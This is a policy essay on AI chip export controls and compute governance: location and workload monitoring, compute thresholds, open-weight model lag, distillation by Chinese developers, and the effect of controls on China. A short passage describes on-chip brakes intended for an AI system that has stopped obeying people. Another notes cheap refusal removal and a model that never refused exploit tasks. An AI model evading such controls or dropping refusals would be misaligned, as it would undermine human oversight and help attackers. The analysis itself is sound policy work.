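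The Chip Security Act now has a good chance of becoming law. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The bill's text, released on 8 December, includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (Hindustan Times, 2026) names the act as one source of the bill's language. Negotiators may have changed details since June, and the House had not yet voted as of 9 December.

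### Who is using the chip?

A chip confirmed to be in Malaysia may still be used by a company in Shenzhen. To find out who is using it, the monitor needs the data centre's operator to identify its customers, much as banks must. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to practical use. Identity checks for large cloud customers would cover the customer's real owners, key staff and stated purpose. Ansari considers such checks straightforward for a single company.

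The United States has no general law requiring cloud companies to verify their customers' identities. A 2023 executive order called for American companies to do so for foreign customers, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Export rules require narrower checks by foreign operators that might rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and by Chinese buyers of the H200 chip. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the defence bill would also require the Commerce Department to license remote access.

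A customer can evade the checks by using a front company or renting from several providers. Ansari describes a proposal for each provider to add up a customer's chip-hours and raise a warning as the total approaches a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. This protects privacy but doesn't catch a customer who stays below the threshold at each provider, unless the providers share their records.

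Identity checks at the data centre may also miss the person misusing the AI. When an AI developer rents chips there, the data centre's owner knows who the developer is but not who uses the developer's models. The developer has to check its own users, and those checks can fail too, as they did when the operator of the biology platform returned within days of Anthropic's ban.

### How much computation does a job take?

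Some laws give developers extra duties if training their model took more than a set amount of computation. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. It requires developers of models above that level to report critical safety incidents, and the large ones among them to publish a safety framework as well.

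At 40 per cent of top speed, about 3,200 H100s could reach the EU's threshold in 90 days, and about 32,000 could reach California's. Both numbers are small for current frontier training. According to Ansari, frontier training runs double in size every six months, which makes them ten times larger in about 20 months. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more developers, including many well behind the frontier. The European Commission can change its threshold, but the act contains no formula for updating it automatically. Raising it would reduce paperwork but exempt more models, including those made with little compute by distillation.

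Under the AI Act as passed, the Commission could start fining developers of general-purpose models in August 2026, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation of the state's law. However, Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and Britain all rely on figures that developers report themselves, and have no independent technical way to verify them. Self-reporting may be good enough for a large company with employees who could expose a false report, but it does nothing about a secret government project. The EU law also exempts systems made only for military or national-security purposes.

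Cloud companies could provide one independent check, because they already record chip-hours for billing. Training a model with 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, takes about 7 million H100-hours at 40 per cent of top speed. A provider that billed a customer for that many hours would know the customer might have crossed the threshold, though not whether the hours went to one model or many. Ansari rates this method as ready to use, but it doesn't work for organisations that own their chips.

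Electricity use is a cruder measure, but it does cover private data centres. Training BLOOM, an older language model, drew an average of about 150 kilowatts. A site with 100,000 leading chips draws more than a thousand times as much, which would be hard to conceal from the power company. But climate simulations or financial modelling could also produce a steady load, and Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would misclassify such work as AI training.

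### Telling training from inference

Training a large model keeps thousands of chips working together for weeks, constantly exchanging updates to the model's weights. Inference handles mostly separate requests, and its load rises and falls as people use the model. These differences affect power draw, memory use and network traffic, which an operator can measure without reading the data.

Software can already use such measurements to distinguish AI training from other work. Ansari reports that classifiers have achieved 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs. Even at that accuracy, most flags can be wrong when training runs are rare. Suppose a cloud company has 1,000 jobs, ten of which are training runs, and the classifier is right 95 per cent of the time about both kinds. It will flag nine or ten of the training runs and about 50 other jobs, so about five out of six flags will be wrong.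 Nobody has systematically tested how well these classifiers work when a customer disguises a job.

Scher and Thiergart prefer to make large training runs physically impractical. Inspectors would divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and a very slow link to the outside. The slow link could still carry text, because a group writing 100,000 word-fragments a second would send out less than a megabyte a second. But one full update to a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes per weight, is 200 gigabytes. Sending it at one megabyte a second would take more than two days, and a training run needs thousands of updates. A group of 128 H100s training on its own would need about six years to reach 10^25 FLOP.

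This limit requires inspectors on site, but not access to anyone's code. Research on distributed training could weaken it, because that research aims to make chips exchange less data. Scher and Thiergart expect such advances to make verification harder, and think monitors might have to watch even fairly small data centres. Some developers also improve a finished model by having it write many answers and rewarding the good ones, so training now includes a lot of inference.

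Even a perfect classifier would reveal little about misuse. The computation used to write a letter to a pensioner looks much the same whether the letter is from a bank or a scammer. Somebody has to read the text to tell them apart, and the companies that host models are best placed to do so.

### Meters, licences and brakes on the chip

A chip that measured or limited its own work would be useful in data centres that inspectors cannot visit. H100s already contain counters that record operations, memory traffic and power use. These counters are meant for debugging and are accessible through firmware, the low-level software that runs the chip. Ansari therefore considers them adequate for cooperative companies but weak against anyone determined to cheat.

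One design would add thousands of small security blocks to each chip. A regulator or the chip's designer would issue a signed licence for a certain amount of computation. The blocks would check the signature, count down the allowance, and stop essential parts of the chip when it ran out, until a new licence arrived. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about half a per cent of the H100's 80 billion transistors. Another design would put a single "guarantee processor" next to the AI chip, in a tamper-resistant enclosure, to monitor the instructions and data going in and out. One enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of blocks, but a single failure could defeat it, and nobody has published how much the guarantee processor would slow the AI chip.

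Ansari judges that on-chip metering still needs research and cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and getting enough of the chips into use another four years. If work started in January 2027, the meters would be widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart were more hopeful about one version of the guarantee processor. They thought engineers could design and test it in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

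Engineers have made more progress on slowing chips down. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026), Ma, Forzani and two Princeton colleagues simulated an Nvidia A100 and restricted parts of its memory system while it ran AI models. They chose four controls: the size, delay and bandwidth of a shared cache, and the rate at which processing units can reach their local memory. Cutting a resource to an eighth reduced performance by up to 80 per cent. The controls can also be selective. Shrinking the cache severely slowed a model's reading of its prompt but hardly affected its writing, while adding delay to the cache did the opposite.

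The circuits would be tiny, and the chip would settle at its new speed in well under a millisecond. Ma and Forzani mainly have in mind an AI system that has stopped obeying people, although they also consider malicious users. They leave it to others to detect the threat and decide when to use the brake, and they assume that an attacker cannot alter the chip. So far the evidence comes from simulation. If the brake cut a chip's speed by 80 per cent, a rich government could make up for it by using five times as many chips.

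Foster wants to go further than the Chip Security Act and plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced AI chips. A chip would have to verify the licence before it could connect. Huizenga's text does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch or any location check that needs physical changes to hardware, but it does not expressly forbid them either.

### Would chip owners be safer or less safe?

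Any monitoring system gives attackers a new target. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy fears that compulsory security mechanisms would create vulnerabilities in American chips. The risk depends on what the mechanism can do. Hackers who took over a system that only times signed replies might learn where chips were or report false locations, while hackers who took over one that issues licences might be able to shut down data centres around the world. This is a good reason to start with location checks and to be much more cautious about remote limits, especially as hospitals and banks may depend on the same chips as AI developers.

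Privacy is a smaller problem for delay checks than for most other kinds of monitoring. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* argues that a chip can confirm its location without sending any additional data. If the landmarks are widely spaced, the monitor would learn only the chip's general area. But a central record of every chip's location and user would be valuable to spies and business rivals, so it would need strong protection. Monitoring workloads is more intrusive because, even without reading the data, it could reveal when a company had begun to train its next model.

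The hardest objection is that buyers may not trust the chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, which Nvidia denied installing. Buyers in friendly countries may also dislike chips that report to Washington, and some might prefer a supplier whose chips don't. At present few could switch, because Huawei makes so few chips by comparison. An independent operator, as CSET recommends, would help, particularly if foreign governments could inspect its code. Huizenga's text would also have Commerce consider looser export rules for chips with security mechanisms, which would help by giving honest buyers something in return for being tracked.

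Ansari argues that a monitoring system should be tamper-evident, meaning that interference leaves signs an inspector can find, but doesn't have to be unbreakable. That should be enough to make commercial smuggling slower and riskier. But a government with a good laboratory could probably defeat the protection on some chips, and it could keep inspectors away from chips on its own territory.

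## Which kinds of misuse would limits on chips prevent?

Limits on chips make large amounts of computing power hard to get, so they can prevent only misuses that need a lot of it. The table compares six ways to misuse AI. Its chip counts are for H100s, and the counts for training are based on the chips averaging 40 per cent of their top speed.

| Way to misuse AI | Computing power needed | Would chip limits prevent it? | What else could? |
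|---|---|---|---|
| Use an account with a commercial model | None of the user's own | No | The developer's filters, identity checks and account closures |
| Run an open-weight model | One gaming card for a small model, 8 to 40 chips for a very large one | No, but they limit how many copies someone can run | A decision not to publish the weights, software repairs, DNA screening |
| Adapt an open-weight model | From a few chips to about 150, for hours | No | Keeping dangerous training data private, and the barriers in the row above |
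| Train a small specialised model | From 1 chip for three days to 700 chips for 90 days | Hardly ever | Keeping dangerous training data private, DNA screening |
| Train a frontier model | More than 32,000 chips for 90 days | Often, or at least delay it | Protecting existing models from theft and distillation |
| Run AI for a whole state | About 720 chips to read everything people in Mali write and say, 40,000 for China | Only at the largest scale | Courts, parliaments, officials who refuse |

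Most of the misuse that AI companies have documented belongs in the first row. The activist who broke into at least 14 organisations, the Russia-linked spies and the consultant in Mali all used Claude on somebody else's chips. A chip shortage would not have stopped them, but Anthropic could notice them and close their accounts because they depended on its service. No company monitors someone who runs an open-weight model on a private server. Chip limits are a serious obstacle only in the last two rows, where the actors are mostly governments and very large companies.

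### What could someone do with 760 H100s?

The licence threshold in the November 2026 remote-access rule is about 760 H100s, which would be far too few to train a frontier model but more than enough to run one.

At 40 per cent of its top speed for 16-bit numbers, an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so 760 of them perform about 3 × 10^17. A training run of 10^25 FLOP would take them 33 million seconds, or a little over a year. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take ten and a half years, by which time the model would be out of date. These estimates are optimistic because they don't include time lost to chip breakdowns or the developer's mistakes.

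If the same chips run a model that somebody else has trained, the main constraint is memory, because all the weights have to fit on the chips at once. An H100 has 80 gigabytes. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, has 744 billion weights, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*. At eight bits per weight, the model takes up 744 gigabytes, so it needs two servers with eight H100s each. If the operator rounds each weight to four bits, which can make the model less accurate, one server is enough. So 760 H100s could run 47 copies at eight bits or 95 at four.

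The largest open-weight models need more chips. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that the Chinese start-up's newest model has 3 trillion weights. Even at four bits per weight, each copy needs three servers, so 760 chips could run 31 copies.

Each copy can handle many requests at once. Generating text uses chips inefficiently. If the chips running GLM-5.2 average a tenth of their top speed and use every weight for each word fragment, together they would write about 50,000 fragments a second, enough for 1,000 AI agents writing 50 each. The espionage group that Anthropic caught in 2025 attacked only about 30 organisations. A chip limit might keep such a group from running a million agents, but the group could still do a great deal of damage with 1,000.

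Running a model is much easier than training one because the developer has already done most of the work. Training takes six operations per weight for each fragment and running takes two, so training on 10 trillion fragments takes as much computation as processing 30 trillion. The UK's AISI allows a model up to 100 million fragments for each attempt to break into its simulated corporate network, so the computation used to train the model once would be enough for 300,000 such attempts. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run.

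Adapting a model also takes little compute, since as few as 1,000 training examples can be enough. If each example were 10,000 tokens long and the operator trained on the set five times, retraining all of GLM-5.2's weights would take about 2 × 10^20 FLOP. Ordinary training methods need about 16 bytes of memory per weight, so the job would require about 150 H100s, but only for about an hour. Methods that train only a small set of added weights need far fewer chips.

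Removing a model's refusals may take even less computing power. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), suggests that attackers often won't need to remove them. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about computer attacks, but it never refused in ten tasks that involved turning a known software flaw into a working attack. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than American models did.

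### How far behind are open-weight models?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with about 16 chips can use an ability that took tens of thousands of chips to create. For most kinds of misuse, the date of publication therefore matters more than any export limit.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag by counting back from its release to the day a publicly available closed model first scored as high on a general index of AI ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. Other flagship open-weight models have been roughly two to six months behind at launch. Raschka notes that the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the true gap could be longer.

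Open-weight models seem to lag further behind the frontier in hacking ability. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from Epoch AI, reached a similar figure, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the gap had broadly held.

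| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model with a similar result | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| General index (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 2 months |
| General ability (CAISI) | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| Simulated networks (AISI) | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 7 months |
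| New, better defended simulated networks (AISI) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | 5 months |

Even with a steady lag behind closed models, open-weight models are becoming more dangerous, because the closed models are improving quickly. In July, AISI would not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Within days, a British and American test put Moonshot's Kimi K3 well behind, with a score of 32.2 per cent against an average of 76.2 per cent for leading American models, as Shen reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). By November, Moonshot had released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which matched Mythos 5 on three of AISI's new networks, although neither model completed the hardest one. The scores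 are not directly comparable because the tests were different, but the improvement suggests that a developer can add a lot of hacking ability without training a new model from scratch.

The lag also depends on the task. SecureWorld reports that GLM-5.2 was roughly level with Anthropic's Mythos at detecting software flaws. When CAISI gave the models a known flaw and asked them to exploit it, Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent. If open-weight models learn to find flaws before they can exploit them well, defenders will benefit, because they need to find a flaw to repair it but don't need to write an attack.

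These lags may not keep shrinking. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the gap briefly closed in 2024 and then reopened in 2025.

The lag is longer for someone with only a personal computer. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that fit on one consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. That estimate is about a year old, and both open-weight models and the frontier have improved a lot since. If the estimate still holds, hardware that millions of people already own will be able to run models about as good as today's best by the end of 2027.

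Chip limits could indirectly lengthen the lag between open-weight models and the frontier by slowing the Chinese companies that train the leading open-weight models. But on Raschka's index, the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was only 177 days behind the frontier on 3 December, compared with 93 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Without any Chinese open-weight models, the lag that day would have been 84 days longer. Stopping American companies from publishing weights would be a separate decision from limiting chips.

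### What does falling cost do to a chip limit?

AI also becomes cheaper to run. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model could do so for 0.04 cents a question.

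The rate varies widely. Roodman and Bye found that costs fell 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. Costs fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) collected estimates from earlier studies, which range from about 3-fold a year on one set of competition problems to 1,000-fold at some levels of performance. All these estimates show costs falling fast, but they differ too much to base a rule on a figure as precise as 13-fold.

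The cost of hacking with AI is falling too. AISI compared pairs of models on tasks that both could solve every time. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model that came out five months later, cost 28 cents. The gap was much smaller between Claude Opus 4.6, at $15.17, and GLM-5.2, at $6.12.

If the whole 13-fold fall in price came from needing less computation, 760 H100s could do as much work a year from now as nearly 10,000 can today. The real change is probably smaller, because part of the fall comes from better chips, which someone limited to H100s would not have, and part may come from companies accepting lower margins or selling at a loss. A real attack also involves retries and checking, and their cost may fall more slowly than the cost of answering a test question.

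Newer chips create another problem for limits based on arithmetic operations, such as the American ones. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power grew only 2.6-fold, so the same computing power could run nearly 1.8 times as many agents. A fixed limit on arithmetic speed would therefore have become looser over that year.

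### Do defenders get new abilities first?

Cheaper AI also helps the companies with the most chips. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of more cost-efficient training. The access effect is that more people can afford a given level of performance. The performance effect is that any given budget buys better performance. When a method makes training ten times cheaper, a small company can use it to catch up with last year's frontier, and the largest developer can use it to move further ahead.

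The largest developers are therefore likely to discover new abilities first, including the dangerous ones. They could use these abilities to protect others before attackers have them, for example by searching for software flaws that weaker models would later find. Pilz and colleagues argue that governments should watch these developers especially closely and require them to share what they learn.

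A simple calculation shows how long the head start might be for people who have to train their own models. If everyone's methods improve at the same rate and budgets stay the same, then:

delay in years = log(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ log(yearly gain in efficiency)

Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Someone with a tenth of the leader's computing power would therefore be about two years behind at the slow rate and seven months behind at the fast one. After that same delay, the owner of 760 H100s could finish in one year a training run that would previously have taken ten.

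The case for chip limits is strongest against a hostile government that trains its own models. Cutting its computing power to a tenth would delay those models by another seven months to two years. A cut that large would be hard to achieve if the government can smuggle chips or make its own. If it were achieved, the delay might be longer than this formula-based estimate, because the largest developers keep increasing their budgets and have stopped publishing many of their best methods.

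But most attackers do not train their own models. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that a developer can remove the cost barrier for everyone by publishing its model's weights. The head start over people who download models, however few chips those people have, is then as long as the time by which open-weight models trail the best closed ones, currently about two to seven months.

The leaders' advantage also shrinks once better models no longer make much difference. Epoch AI found that American adults could identify AI-generated pictures from early versions of the image generator Midjourney about 71 per cent of the time, but those from models released since 2025 only 54 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. Better image models can hardly make fakes more convincing to people, so keeping the next model from a propagandist would achieve little. Defenders in such areas may have to rely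 on having more chips instead of better models, for example to check far more images than any one person could produce.

Sometimes the largest investor in computing power is the one doing harm. A government that monitors its citizens benefits from the performance effect just as a responsible company does, and those citizens cannot get ahead of it.

### Is the delay long enough?

AISI considers the gap between closed and open-weight models a short but useful time for defenders to prepare. For software, how useful it is depends on how fast people install fixes. Suppose a leading closed model finds a serious flaw in software used by 10,000 companies, and the software's maker publishes a fix at once. If half of the remaining companies install it each month, 625 will still be exposed after a four-month gap and about 80 after a seven-month gap. If half of the remaining companies install it every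 three months instead, about 4,000 will still be exposed after four months and 2,000 after seven.

Defenders also need access to the leading model during those months. Anthropic at first gave its Mythos model only to selected partners, which kept it from most attackers but also from many of the small companies that most needed help. Wider access would let more people look for flaws in their own systems, but would also give attackers more chances to misuse the model. A reasonable compromise is to start with the people who maintain widely used software, since one repair there can protect thousands of companies.

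A few months would help much less against biological weapons. Even the first covid-19 vaccines took almost 11 months from publication of the virus's genetic sequence to authorisation, and nobody can develop a vaccine against an engineered virus that does not exist yet. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that a weaker model had helped design. DNA suppliers could use the time to update their screening software, which would help against attackers who have to order DNA.

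Fraud is somewhere in between. Banks could use a few months' warning to add checks on unusual transfers, but teaching millions of pensioners to distrust a familiar voice on the phone would be much harder.

### Is computing power a good measure of danger?

The computer scientist Sara Hooker objects that the amount of computation used to train a model is a poor proxy for how dangerous it is. Pilz and colleagues report that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train. One H100 could do that in about three days, and 760 could do it in under six minutes. AlphaFold is a valuable scientific tool, but a similar model with a more dangerous purpose would need just as few chips. A huge model trained only to recommend films could exceed any compute threshold and still be harmless.

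Training computation becomes a worse proxy for a dangerous ability as the computation needed to produce that ability falls. If it falls tenfold, a threshold that once caught every model with the ability will start to miss some. Running a model for longer, or retraining it on a few well-chosen examples, can also make it more capable while adding little to its total training computation.

Defenders of thresholds reply that computation is only a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. A developer can estimate how much computation a model will take before training it, but can test what the model does only afterward. Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year and five of them are dangerous. If four of the five are among the 20 that took the most computation to train, testing those 20 would find most of the dangerous models for a fiftieth of the work. Pilz and colleagues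 think that most dangerous abilities will probably appear first in large general-purpose models, which supports this approach. But the filter works best for the first model with a dangerous ability and gets worse as smaller models gain the same ability.

Sastry and colleagues favour using computing power to govern AI, but they accept much of the objection. They list small specialised models with dangerous abilities as one limit of their approach, and suggest governments will need other methods for small-scale uses such as specialised military AI.

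The reply that a threshold is only a first filter is convincing when exceeding the threshold only triggers tests and reports. A developer whose harmless model exceeds it loses some time and money, and a regulator can lower the threshold if tests show that smaller models have become dangerous. The reply is less convincing for chip limits, because a buyer who stays below the limit can train or run a dangerous model without anyone testing it.

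## Have chip controls held back AI in China, and at what cost?

American chip controls mainly target China, so after four years they should have affected Chinese AI. Whether they have worked depends on their goal, which could be to leave China with fewer chips, weaker models, less capacity to run models for its companies and citizens, or an army that uses AI less. Achieving one of these doesn't guarantee the others, because a country short of chips can still use most of them to train one good model, and an army can do a lot with a mediocre model.

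The effect of chip controls on Chinese AI is hard to isolate because nobody can observe how China would have done without them. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, divides China's AI ability into two parts. The homegrown part comes from Chinese chips, researchers and data. The rest comes from the United States, through smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage and the help that American models give Chinese researchers. Chip controls restrict some of these routes and push developers towards others, but a comparison of finished models shows only the total. If Chinese models are seven months behind, the gap without the controls might have been two months, or it might still have been seven.

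### Fewer chips

The evidence is clearest on the number of chips. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, by Barath Harithas, projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, excluding smuggled and rented chips. American chips are also faster on average, and the United States has received about seven times as much computing power as China since 2022. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* puts US firms' share of the world's computing power at 96 per cent, but it classifies chips by who designed them, so an Nvidia chip in Beijing counts as American.

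American companies would probably have bought more chips than Chinese ones even without the controls. But Chinese buyers have paid smugglers up to twice the manufacturer's price, which suggests that they wanted many more chips than they could legally get. Some developers have said so. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told an interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers took up most of his team's resources, while OpenAI could devote a lot of computing power to research. Developers that are behind have a reason to blame their chip supply, but these complaints fit the chip counts.

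Lin's remark is also one of the few clues about deployment. It suggests that Chinese companies put keeping their services running ahead of research, so a shortage may weaken next year's models before customers notice it. There is even less evidence on military use. Chinese military bodies have tried to buy American chips, but no public evidence shows what they gave up when they could not get them.

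### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of ability. On that index, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind.

Comparisons of scores make the gap look much smaller. Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7 per cent, according to Caixin Global (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 6 per cent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. In October the state-owned newspaper China Daily put the gap at about 3 per cent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

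These figures conflict less than they seem to, because models are improving so quickly that a gap of a few per cent in score can mean a lag of several months. In early 2026 the best open-weight models were eight points behind the best closed ones on Epoch AI's index. That was about 5 per cent of the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, and it corresponded to a lag of four months.

A lag in months also depends on how it is measured. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 notes that companies release models at irregular intervals and that two models rarely get the same score. Suppose a Chinese model scores 150 in June, and American models scored 148 the previous November and 153 in January. The lag is seven months if measured from the November model and five if measured from the January model. scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth curve to each side's results and compare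 the curves.

None of the measurements from 2026 suggests that the gap was widening before November, but they come from different tests, so they don't prove that it was closing.

### The delays of November 2026

In the autumn of 2026, American companies got better at preventing Chinese developers from distilling their models, and on 19 November the remote-access rule took effect. A week later Reuters, citing anonymous sources, reported that two leading Chinese developers faced delays (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026).

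Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion weights, and one source said the new rule could delay it to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the interval between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. That would delay Kimi K4 until about mid-2027.

The chip rule had been in force for only a week when GLM-5.5 was delayed in November, so it can hardly explain the delay. The source blamed the delay partly on safeguards against distillation. So far, the best evidence of a slowdown concerns access to American models at least as much as access to chips, and the effect of the chip rule is still a forecast.

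Still, the forecast is plausible for Moonshot, which rents most of its computing power. Nvidia chips outside China were decisive in developing Kimi K3, according to a report by The Information cited in KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026). Yam News (2026) reports that computing power inside China cannot fill the gap, and that Moonshot has cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. At about $7 an hour per chip, $150 million would rent about 2,400 chips for a year, around seven times the rule's licensing threshold. As a large customer, Moonshot would probably have got a discount, and so more chips.

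The price of renting an Nvidia B300 outside China fell 7 per cent between the end of October and 24 November, to $7.19 an hour, as one would expect if Chinese customers were leaving. Asian data centres were also looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones. Rental prices inside China would be more informative, because a shortage there should push them up.

According to the headline of *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026), Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. If that is right, the new restrictions would leave them about two months further behind than they have been on average since 2023.

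### Getting by with fewer chips

A shortage of chips gives developers a reason to use each one more efficiently. Z.ai filled a hole in its schedule with GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion weights and, the company says, matches models three or four times its size. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) attributes DeepSeek's success to careful use of memory and to synthetic data (training material written by a model). Analysts cited in Osmonbekov's *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* (2026) also think that distillation is not the only reason Chinese labs have narrowed the gap.

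Developers are also looking for other chips. Z.ai has partly switched on a data centre that uses Chinese chips, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). Moonshot plans to approach Chinese chipmakers and is trying to rent more chips in Europe. The American rule also applies to European data centres, so renting there may help only temporarily unless Moonshot spreads its rentals across many small providers.

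Distillation saves chips in a different way, mostly because the imitator doesn't have to repeat the experiments and training that made the stronger model's answers good. Producing the answers that the imitator copies takes little computation. If a model with 100 billion weights wrote 190 million answers of 1,000 word-fragments each, it would use about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

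In its September 2026 report, Anthropic attributed distillation campaigns against Claude to seven Chinese developers, and gave totals for five of them:

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
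| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

The totals cover different periods, so they can't be compared directly. DeepSeek's daily rate was more than three times Moonshot's. In February, Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting about 16 million exchanges through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The later figures are much higher, but better detection could explain some of the increase.

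OpenAI has similarly accused users linked to Moonshot of trying to extract its models' reasoning. On 8 September the US National Security Agency and other agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). EconoTimes notes that none of these disclosures measures how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI.

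### What the accused say

Moonshot denied in July that Kimi K3 owed its performance to distillation and attributed it to the company's own improvements to the model's design. The Chinese government insisted that the country's progress was its own, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). Outside researchers complained that Washington had shown no evidence, according to Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026). Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reported that Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the September accusations.

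China's commerce ministry called the American charges groundless. It said distillation is a neutral technique that developers use everywhere, including in the United States, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told Chen and Zhang that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder".

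The ministry is right that distillation is common, and Anthropic calls it a legitimate method when the owner of the stronger model agrees. But that does not rebut the charge of using thousands of fake accounts to do it without permission. The researchers' complaint was fair in July, before Anthropic had published its detailed account, but it is weaker now. Anthropic is still a competitor, though, and only it can see the logs behind its claims. The strongest evidence may come from people familiar with the Chinese companies, who told Reuters that better safeguards had slowed Z.ai and Moonshot. That would not have happened if distillation had contributed nothing. Reuters also reported that Moonshot has switched to distilling models from Google and Meta.

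### Does the gap in computing power compound?

Supporters of the controls expect their effect to grow. CSIS estimates that training GPT-4 took about 25,000 chips, and cites forecasts that a single frontier model could need millions by 2030. For now China can cope by concentrating its chips. A project using 100,000 chips would take up about 2 per cent of the 4.6 million in the CSIS projection. A project using 3 million would take up 65 per cent, and China would have to combine old, new, smuggled and domestic chips that do not work well together. In this view the controls can work even if some chips get through, so long as a frontier model needs more chips than China can improvise a way to combine.

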